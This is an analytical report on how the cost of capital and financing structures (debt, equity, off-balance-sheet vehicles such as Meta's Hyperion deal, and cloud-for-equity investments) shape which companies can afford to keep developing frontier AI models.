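# Cost of capital and financing structure: who can afford to stay at the AI frontier

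## What the frontier costs and how the price of capital decides who can pay

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for funding a company or project. It matters in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and they commit to much of that spending before they know what customers will pay for the result. A few belong to larger groups whose profits can cover this spending. The others borrow, sell shares, or lease equipment that someone else borrowed to buy, and the terms they can get help determine which of them keep building such models.

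### Who is at the frontier

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at most a few months behind the most capable publicly available model. In December 2026 three companies comfortably meet that standard: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with its Gemini models. When the research group Epoch AI asked in November how well AI could do its own staff's work, the first two models it named were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Our latest work*).

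Meta and SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's xAI, are also near the frontier. Epoch AI counted them with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. Anthropic was then "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in computing, but a year later its models are level or better, so the amount a lab can spend on computing does not by itself determine its ranking. The strongest Chinese developers trail by some months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a July test in which British and American government evaluators had models attempt a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Beijing company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The paper describes the gap as real but narrowing, and puts the combined American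 and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%.

### What a developer pays for

The best-known expense is the final training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce the model a company releases, but it is a small part of the total. Before it, researchers run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and the share spent on final runs was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

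AI companies also pay for inference, the computing a model uses to answer customers, and that bill grows with sales. For 2025, Epoch AI split Anthropic's expenses of roughly $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The split is approximate because it rests on press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, and it was out of date within months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's total operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion.

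### Training runs: the 2024 projections and what happened

The standard study of training costs is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and that the hardware it ran on cost $800 million to buy. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them is where finance comes in. The smaller one is an amortized cost: it charges the run only for the value the chips lost while the run lasted. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as newer ones offer more computing per dollar, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip then keeps about 72% of its value after one year, and the cost of a run is approximately

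cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × length of the run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

where the last two factors multiply to 0.32. The amortized cost is the right one for asking whether a model earned its keep. But a supplier wants to be paid for the whole machine, and a developer that buys its own chips has to find the $800 million, or someone willing to lend it.

Amortized costs for the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and from this Cottier and colleagues projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected more: close to a billion dollars for a single run in 2024 and up to ten billion within the two years after. Amodei also said that a model might one day cost $100 billion to build, as ITPro recalled in *$200 billion to build a data center?*

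Final training runs have cost less than projected. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That means costs doubled each year, whereas the 2.4-fold annual trend would have produced a run about 18 times as expensive as GPT-4. Epoch's record covers only models whose training it can estimate, so it would omit a costlier run that the developer kept quiet. Even so, the projections were wrong mostly because they focused on the final run. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues thought it notable that developing a frontier model cost more than $100 million in total, and they concluded that only the largest companies and governments might be able to continue. Spending has since grown enough to make that a fair worry, more because of experiments and inference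 than because of the final run.

### The price of a gigawatt

Developers now buy so much computing that the industry measures it by electric power. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, powers several hundred thousand of today's chips. Estimates of what a one-gigawatt data center costs vary widely. In May 2026 Epoch AI put a typical one at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Its earlier estimate was $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was assuming later, more expensive generations of chips.

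Comparing such a sum with a year's revenue means spreading it over the life of the equipment and adding the return that investors require. Epoch AI did this for a data center owned by a large American cloud company and got about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. The result depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to stay useful, which nobody can yet check. The yearly cost is $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

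### Debt, equity and what each one costs

A company that lacks the money can raise it through debt or equity. Debt is a loan, and the company owes interest and repayment on fixed dates whether or not business is good. Equity is a share of ownership. Shareholders are promised no payment and can claim only what remains after the company has paid everyone else, so they ask for a higher expected return than lenders do.

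If a borrower fails, holders of senior debt collect first and holders of junior debt get what is left, so junior lenders charge more interest. The credit spread is the usual measure of how risky lenders think a borrower is. It is the interest rate the borrower pays minus the rate on government debt of the same length. If the government borrows for five years at 4% and a company at 6%, the company's spread is two percentage points. A company that raises 60% of its money as debt at 6% and 40% as equity on which investors expect 15% has an average cost of capital of 9.6%, before taxes.

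The cost of equity is harder to see, because no contract states it. What a founder sees is the valuation, meaning the price investors put on the whole company, and this works as the price of equity. Suppose a lab needs $20 billion. If investors value it at $1.25 trillion before the sale, the new shareholders receive 20/1,270 of the company, about 1.6%. At $125 billion before the sale they receive 20/145, about 14%. The same chips cost the existing owners nearly nine times as large a slice, and a lab that must come back to the market every year at the lower valuation soon belongs to other people. (Owners can separate money from control, up to a point: Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, and gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.)

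A high valuation may, however, reflect expectations of enormous profits rather than investors' willingness to accept a low return. The two are difficult to tell apart from outside, which complicates the analysis later in this report.

### Why access can matter more than the interest rate

Take $35 billion of chips, bought with a loan that the developer repays in equal yearly payments. With a loan L, an interest rate r and n years, each payment is

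payment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

In a deal for chips that Anthropic leases, lenders charged 5.75% on senior debt with a supplier's guarantee and 8.5% on junior debt without one, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Both are realistic rates, and 20% can represent the rate for a company that lenders barely trust.

| Interest rate | Repaid over 3 years | Repaid over 5 years | Repaid over 30 years |
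|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | $13.0 billion a year | $8.25 billion a year | $2.5 billion a year |
| 8.5% | $13.7 billion a year | $8.88 billion a year | $3.3 billion a year |
| 20% | $16.6 billion a year | $11.7 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year |

On a five-year loan, losing the guarantee and the senior position raises the payment by less than 8%, and even a 20% rate raises it by only 42%. For something long-lived such as a power station, shown in the right-hand column, going from 5.75% to 20% nearly triples the payment. The rate matters less for chips because the lender wants the money back before the equipment is obsolete, so most of each payment returns the principal and interest has little time to build up. A borrower at 5.75% who must repay in three years pays more each year than a borrower at 20% who has five.

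Paying 20% would still hurt, since the extra $3.45 billion a year is more than Anthropic spent in 2025 on staff and everything else besides computing. A company with fast-growing sales could manage that expense, but not a refusal of financing, because it would then need the whole $35 billion at once or go without the chips. Economists call it capital rationing when a company cannot raise the amount it wants at any rate it could afford. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss gave the classic explanation in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981). A lender that raises its rate drives off careful borrowers and keeps the reckless ones, so past some point it does better to turn applicants away than to charge them more.

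A lab that can't get a good loan may still be able to rent computing by the month. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. It told investors that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it had not ordered enough capacity in time. A lab that suppliers didn't trust to pay for ten years would have to pay the short-term price permanently.

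### Staying costs more than entering

A frontier model stays at the frontier for only months, while a chip factory or a toll road earns money for decades after its owner has paid for it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* that in November 2024 each of the four top-ranked labs had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. In September 2023 no other model matched GPT-4, but a little over a year later 16 labs had models that beat the original version.

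The outlay recurs, and each round is bigger than the last. Epoch AI estimates that yearly spending on computing grows about fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. When spending quadruples every year, the current year's bill is three times the total for all earlier years; at threefold growth, it is twice. A newcomer that skipped the early years has therefore missed little of the total spending. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as proof that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. The companies already there keep their staff, their customers and some ageing chips, but their past spending does very little to spare them the next round.

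Followers make it worse by shortening the period in which a lead is profitable. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can read what the leaders publish, train on the outputs of their models, or just learn that something is possible, and so skip many of the failed experiments. If so, followers should put a larger share of their research computing into final runs. MiniMax does this, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save, and only companies behind the frontier can save this way.

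### Fixed costs, concentration and the long purse

Korinek and Vipra explain why such an industry might shrink to a few firms. Training a model is a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many customers use it. Adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller fixed cost, and serving each further request is cheap. The average cost per request therefore falls as a company grows. Because one model can both write code and plan holidays, a large company can also spread the cost over many markets. If the fixed cost rises while the market stays the same size, the market can support fewer developers. In the first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), they saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A year later, after new firms had entered, they gave more weight to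 how better models enlarge the market, which works against concentration. They thought it unclear whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster.

The two leading independent labs have so far met rising computing costs with rising revenue. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and its computing bill grew more slowly than that. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, about in step with its spending on computing. But a growing market can support more developers only if sales are spread among them, and at present they are not. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's figures.

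Fixed costs also leave developers open to price wars. Once a model exists, its owner gains from selling at any price above the cost of serving it, and Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought in 2024 that prices barely covered that serving cost. Developers can't recover the cost of training at such prices, but those with money from other sources can wait out a price war.

This is the setting of the "long purse" argument from corporate finance, which holds that a well-funded firm can keep prices low, or spending high, until a poorer rival gives up. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein showed in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990) why a poorer firm might be unable to borrow enough to outlast a richer one, even if its prospects are good. In their model, a firm needs outside money in each of two periods, and its investors cannot verify what it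 earned in the first, so its managers could keep the proceeds of a good year and report a bad one. Investors deter this by threatening to withhold the second round if the firm pays back too little. But the threat also gives a richer rival a reason to spoil the firm's first period, because a poor result cuts off its funding even when a second round would have been worth financing. Investors can promise to be more forgiving after a poor result, which reduces what the rival gains by causing one but gives the managers less reason to be honest.

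Independent AI labs fit this theory well, since they raise money in rounds and each round depends on how the last model did. If a company with other income released a better model a month before a weaker lab's next share sale, it could have the same effect as a deliberate price war, even if the company intended no harm. Evidence of deliberate predation is thin. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but prices also fall because models get cheaper to serve. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months after GPT-4. The theory suggests that money from a parent company, a founder or a state that will keep funding a lab after a bad year is worth more to the lab than the same amount from a backer who can stop after the first disappointment.

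### Which came first, the money or the success?

This implies that well-financed developers should outlast the rest, and the developers at the frontier are generally very well financed. But investors also like to fund developers that are already succeeding, so the wealth of the leading labs doesn't show whether cheap capital led to their success or resulted from it.

Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether capital leads to commercial success or follows it. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and found that lenders had arranged much of it in early 2026, before annualized revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May. That timing suggests the money came first. Yet Anthropic's revenue had already grown ninefold during 2025, so the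 lenders had evidence of growth to rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also counts $141 billion raised by October 2026, of which the company still had $131 billion on hand, and that unspent money cannot have paid for the models that attracted it.

A lab's spending to stay ahead can also raise its cost of equity, as happened to OpenAI in spring 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's heavy spending on computing had reduced investors' appetite for its shares.

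Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to limit frontier computing in the near term. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing. Both could be right about different borrowers. Epoch's evidence comes from a lab that was already successful, and Google and the chip designer Broadcom had promised to cover part of its lenders' losses, so it is weak evidence about a company that lenders turned away.

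Better evidence would come from labs funded for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a founder's existing fortune, a parent company's advertising profits or a government's wish for a national champion. If such labs reach the frontier and stay there, funding is part of the reason. A richly funded lab that falls behind anyway would show that money is not enough, and a lab that keeps up on a small budget would be even stronger evidence against the idea that capital decides.

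## Alphabet and Meta: paying from profits, bonds and off-balance-sheet vehicles

Advertising pays for two of the labs at or near the frontier. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which took in $63.4 billion from Google Search in the third quarter of 2026. Meta took in $64.6 billion that quarter, all but about $1.5 billion of it from advertising. Neither lab has to convince outside investors that its last model was good before it trains the next one, so the two are a useful test of how much cheap capital helps a lab stay at the frontier.

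For years the parent companies could pay for AI from their earnings. In December 2025 Sung Cho, a fund manager at Goldman Sachs, said the large technology companies had covered 90% of their AI capital spending to date from operating cash and 10% from debt, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* Less than a year later, Alphabet and Meta were both spending more than their businesses brought in.

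### How far spending has outrun cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business generates. Capital spending is what the company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, and when it is negative the company must use savings, borrow or sell shares.

| Company | Period | Capital spending | Share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
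|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | $51.4 billion | 121% | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $34.9 billion | 106% | −$2.1 billion |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $210.7 billion | 125% | −$42.4 billion |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | below 100% | positive |

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Profit reflects only the value that equipment loses during the period, as does the amortized cost of a training run. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation for the quarter against $51.4 billion of purchases, so most of the cost of this year's chips has not yet been deducted from its profits.

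A single quarter's figures can also be misleading. Unpaid customer bills, tax payments, inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash, and without them its operations would have covered all of its capital spending. Some of that money went into AI anyway. Google now sells complete systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Over those nine months the shortfall was about $5 billion on $132 billion of capital spending, which is very small for a company of Alphabet's size.

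Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a figure of $300 billion for 2027. Its operations generated about $180 billion in cash over the past twelve months. Unless that grows by two thirds, Alphabet will need more outside money than it ever has before. It has also signed contracts to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That total equals about five years of operating cash at the current rate, and it excludes $130.5 billion of leases that have not started and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

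Meta's deficit is smaller but arrived as quickly. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a deficit of $2.1 billion, compared with a surplus of $10.6 billion a year earlier. Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) reports that Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, nearly double the 2025 figure. In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, about 75% of what its operations generate in a quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

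Amazon (2026) reported the largest deficit of the four. Its capital budget for 2026 is $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, though D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that this includes robots and satellites. Only Microsoft still has cash left over, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Its capital spending growth has slowed to 30% a year, compared with Alphabet's 114%.

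### What they pay to borrow

In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, together more than four times its cash deficit. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion sale of equity, of which Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion. Meta has so far relied on debt. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.7 billion at the end of June, and the company plans to create a new class of shares in January 2027.

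Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, with AAA the highest grade. At the end of 2025, S&P graded Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA−. Meta's grade is the lowest of the four but only three steps from the top of a scale with more than twenty, and the difference costs Meta very little. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, it paid 1.1 percentage points more than the US government on the 40-year portion. Alphabet, two grades higher, paid 1.07 points more on a 50-year bond the following week. Both companies have borrowed heavily since, and those premiums may have risen.

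The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as their bank, published two studies of this borrowing in 2026. In the first, *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees compared Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with other American companies. The five historically carried substantially less debt because their profits covered their investments. Their capital spending then grew, both in dollars and as a share of revenue, until it exceeded the free cash they had left, and the researchers concluded that the companies would have to turn to debt. They doubted that selling shares would help much, since AI valuations swing widely and new shares dilute existing owners.

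Alphabet's share sale five months later suggests that they were too pessimistic about equity, at least for the strongest company. At Alphabet's valuation, the sale diluted existing owners only slightly, and shares, unlike bonds, never have to be repaid. But the share price can change quickly, and Alphabet's fell more than 11% in the hours after its October results. Search revenue had also disappointed, so the cash deficit doesn't explain the whole fall, and Meta's shares rose after it reported a deficit of its own.

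Aldasoro and colleagues also studied private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and from under 1% to nearly 8% of all private credit. Applying forecasts of 50% to 300% growth in AI investment, they estimated that these loans would total $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. AI borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. Loan lengths were also similar, at just under five years.

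They warned that the near-equal spreads showed lenders treating AI companies as average risks while shareholders priced them for extraordinary profits, so either the lenders were underestimating the danger or the shareholders were overestimating the gains. But a lender gets only its interest however well the borrower does, so a company with some chance of enormous success and some chance of failure can reasonably have both an ordinary loan rate and a very high share price.

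The 6.2-point spread is also a poor guide to borrowing costs at Meta or Alphabet. The average AI loan in the data was $169 million, and the category included any company the data firm PitchBook classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. Borrowers like these pay five or six times the spread Meta paid on its longest bonds, a fair indication of how much cheaper debt is for a large, profitable parent company.

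### How Meta financed Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta announced a financing arrangement for Hyperion, a very large data center campus it is building in Louisiana. Most of the money for the campus does not appear among Meta's debts.

Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to build and own the campus. Funds that Blue Owl manages took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. The venture pays for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta supplies the chips separately.

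Blue Owl's investors put their money in through Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle, which is a company created to hold the assets, contracts and debt of a single transaction. World Finance, citing the Financial Times, reports that private credit funds lent the vehicle $27 billion and Blue Owl contributed $3 billion of equity, so 90% of the money is borrowed.

When the buildings are ready, Meta rents them. The first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, and the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans, which run until 2049. Lenders would not advance $27 billion for more than two decades against a four-year lease alone, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the venture the difference, up to a cap.

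It was mainly the guarantee that persuaded lenders. S&P rated the vehicle's debt A+, one step below Meta itself, although the vehicle's only asset is its share of a half-built campus with a single tenant. Lenders still charged about 2.25 percentage points over US government debt, roughly twice the spread on the 40-year bonds that Meta sold the same month. On $27 billion, the extra 1.15 points come to about $310 million a year at the start, less cash than Meta's operations generate in a day. The two debts differ in length, so this is only a rough estimate of the cost of keeping the loans off Meta's balance sheet and having the right to leave early.

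Suppose Meta leaves after its first four years, when the vehicle still owes $24 billion, and the campus sells for only $10 billion. If the guarantee's cap is high enough, Meta pays the missing $14 billion and the lenders recover everything. Blue Owl's investors lose their $3 billion, and Meta loses the value of its 20% stake. If the cap is too low, the lenders lose the rest. They are most exposed if Meta leaves because it is in financial trouble, since the guarantee would then be worth least. They also carry the risk on any debt outstanding after the sixteenth year.

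### Why the debt stays off Meta's books

Adding $27 billion to Meta's long-term debt would raise it by about a third. American accounting rules require a company to include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it both controls the decisions that most affect that entity's results and stands to bear a significant part of the gains or losses. The guarantee leaves Meta with significant risk, so whether it must include the debt depends on control, which Meta says it does not have.

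The lease could still create a large liability, because a tenant must record the rent it has committed to. But it counts rent from later terms only if it is reasonably certain to renew, and it counts a guarantee payment only if it will probably have to make one. Because the first term is four years, Meta can record four years of rent instead of twenty. To record only this rent, Meta must judge that it is not reasonably certain to renew and that it probably won't have to pay under the guarantee. These judgements are hard to reconcile, because if Meta might well leave, it runs a real risk of having to pay, and if it will almost certainly stay, most of the later rent is as binding in practice as a loan. Both can hold only if Meta's plans are open or the campus would keep its value without Meta.

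The second BIS study, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), calls such obligations "shadow borrowing". In the usual arrangement it describes, which closely resembles Hyperion, a technology company holds a minority stake, signs leases and sometimes gives guarantees, while private credit funds and other institutions hold the debt. Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026), which attributes the study to Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, reports that Meta helped popularize the method.

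Eren, Krohn and Todorov found that ordinary bonds were still the main source of outside money for hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data center networks. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly for longer than five years. Alphabet's bond sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to more than a quarter of that amount. The cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had risen, especially for those with lower ratings. The three economists give no total for shadow borrowing, so nobody can yet add it to the bonds to work out how much these companies owe altogether.

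They worry mainly about how trouble would spread. Banks provide credit lines to the vehicles, which may need new loans when private lenders are less willing to lend or when several guarantees fall due together. Aldasoro and colleagues thought the wider risk was moderate. Spending on data centers and chip factories was about 1% of American GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s. However, growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended.

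Long-term debt suits the longer-lasting parts of a data center better than its chips. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a data center's cost and the equipment inside for three quarters. At Microsoft, about 75% of capital spending now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Hyperion's lenders financed the part that should still be useful in 2049, which is much less risky than lending for decades against chips.

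### Is cheap capital enough?

Access to money on good terms is not enough to produce a leading model. Of the four companies, only Alphabet has one. Its Gemini models are at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has a profitable parent. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "our first frontier model" in that month's results (Meta, 2026). Amazon, the biggest spender of the four, advertises other developers' models to its cloud customers. The additions it listed in October came from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Microsoft trains its own MAI models but has built its AI business largely on OpenAI's.

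Amazon and Microsoft are weaker evidence than their budgets suggest, because they buy most of their chips to rent out. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, with most companies using several of them. A company that believes this can profit from every leading model without owning one. Both companies also hold stakes in the labs they supply, and Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI kept it from pursuing the most advanced AI on its own until October 2025. Their record shows that a rich company may choose not to compete at the frontier, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if they had put the same money into their own models.

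Meta has no cloud business comparable in size to Alphabet's, so it bought its computing mostly for itself. Epoch AI counted it among the five labs with the most computing in late 2025. Yet Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and Meta needed another year and a half to produce a model it would call frontier, though it clearly lacked neither money nor chips.

Meta has run an AI research laboratory since 2013, so a late start explains little here. Its response suggests that the problem was people and management. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then offered some researchers pay packages reported at over $100 million. Muse Wonder followed about 16 months after the reorganisation, close to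 the 17 months that xAI took from its founding to reach the top three. Meta used cheap capital to pay for the new team too, but only after it had recognised that computing power alone was not enough.

Alphabet had assembled its AI researchers much earlier. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google has also made its own AI chips for more than a decade. These advantages depended on Alphabet's profits, which funded them through years when they earned little. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. Few outside investors would have accepted this from a laboratory best known for playing Go. Still, OpenAI overtook Google with ChatGPT in late 2022, when Google had far more money and more computing power.

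Companies also cannot buy computing capacity faster than suppliers can deliver it, however good their credit. Alphabet told investors in July that it was renting capacity from other cloud companies, at a higher cost than its own, because it could not build fast enough.

Both companies did get a second attempt from their parents' profits. An independent lab that had released Llama 4 would have had to go to investors with a poor result, which is when Bolton and Scharfstein's theory predicts that funding stops. Meta instead nearly doubled its capital spending the following year. Google could likewise spend the years after ChatGPT's release catching up. There are only two such recoveries, and both companies had capable researchers as well as money, but the recoveries fit the long-purse argument better than the idea that the company that can borrow most cheaply wins.

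That protection depends on who can stop the spending. Both companies now have negative free cash flow, so they need outside investors to fund part of each year's budget. Those investors can sell their shares or demand higher interest, but they will find it hard to do more at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and the shares planned for January 2027 will carry no votes.

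## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as investors in the labs that buy their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic had no parent company to cover years of losses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing, have partly filled that role by investing tens of billions of dollars in the two labs. The labs have promised to spend several times as much on computing from these investors.

### How a cloud-for-equity deal works

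In a cloud-for-equity deal, a cloud company invests in an AI lab and the lab commits to buy that company's computing. The investor pays in cash, or in credits that the lab can spend only on the investor's cloud. In return it gets shares or convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. The lab's commitment usually runs for years and is often take-or-pay, meaning the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. As the lab uses the computing, the investor records the payments as revenue. If other investors later pay a higher price for the lab's shares, the cloud company marks up its stake and reports the increase as profit.

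Suppose a cloud company pays $4 billion for 20% of a lab. The lab promises to spend all $4 billion on the company's cloud over four years. Each $1 billion of computing costs the cloud company $600 million to supply. At the end of the first year, other investors put in $10 billion, valuing the lab at $100 billion, including the new money. The new shares reduce the cloud company's holding to 18%, which is now worth $18 billion.

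| Event in the first year | Cash | Revenue | Profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys its shares | −$4.0 billion | none | none |
| Lab buys computing | +$0.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Others buy shares at a higher price | none | none | $14.0 billion |
| Total | −$3.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $14.4 billion |

The cloud company reports a profit of $14.4 billion in a year when its cash fell by $3.6 billion. Nearly all of that profit is a paper gain, which the company can turn into cash only by selling the shares.

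Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on the holding in the first quarter of 2026, after a new funding round and the conversion of some of its notes. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon as reporting a further increase of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, when the next round set a higher price. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker estimates that such gains made up roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow was negative over the 12 months to September.

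Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's losses as its own. Those losses cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, even though OpenAI's valuation was rising.

### The main deals, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. It then built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. By October 2024 it had invested $13.75 billion, according to public reports cited in the US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft was reportedly entitled to up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits. It also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

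The exclusivity weakened as OpenAI's need for computing outgrew what Microsoft would build. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Microsoft then held a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud.

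Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, all in convertible notes. Anthropic reportedly promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion more and offered a further $20 billion, of which it has since invested $5 billion. The remaining $15 billion becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity.

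Google had announced investments of $2.55 billion in Anthropic by late 2023, and Anthropic had promised at least $3 billion of cloud spending. Google added $1 billion in early 2025 and $10 billion in 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts Anthropic published for its stock market listing also let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google may buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, which would reduce the amount left under a linked financing agreement.

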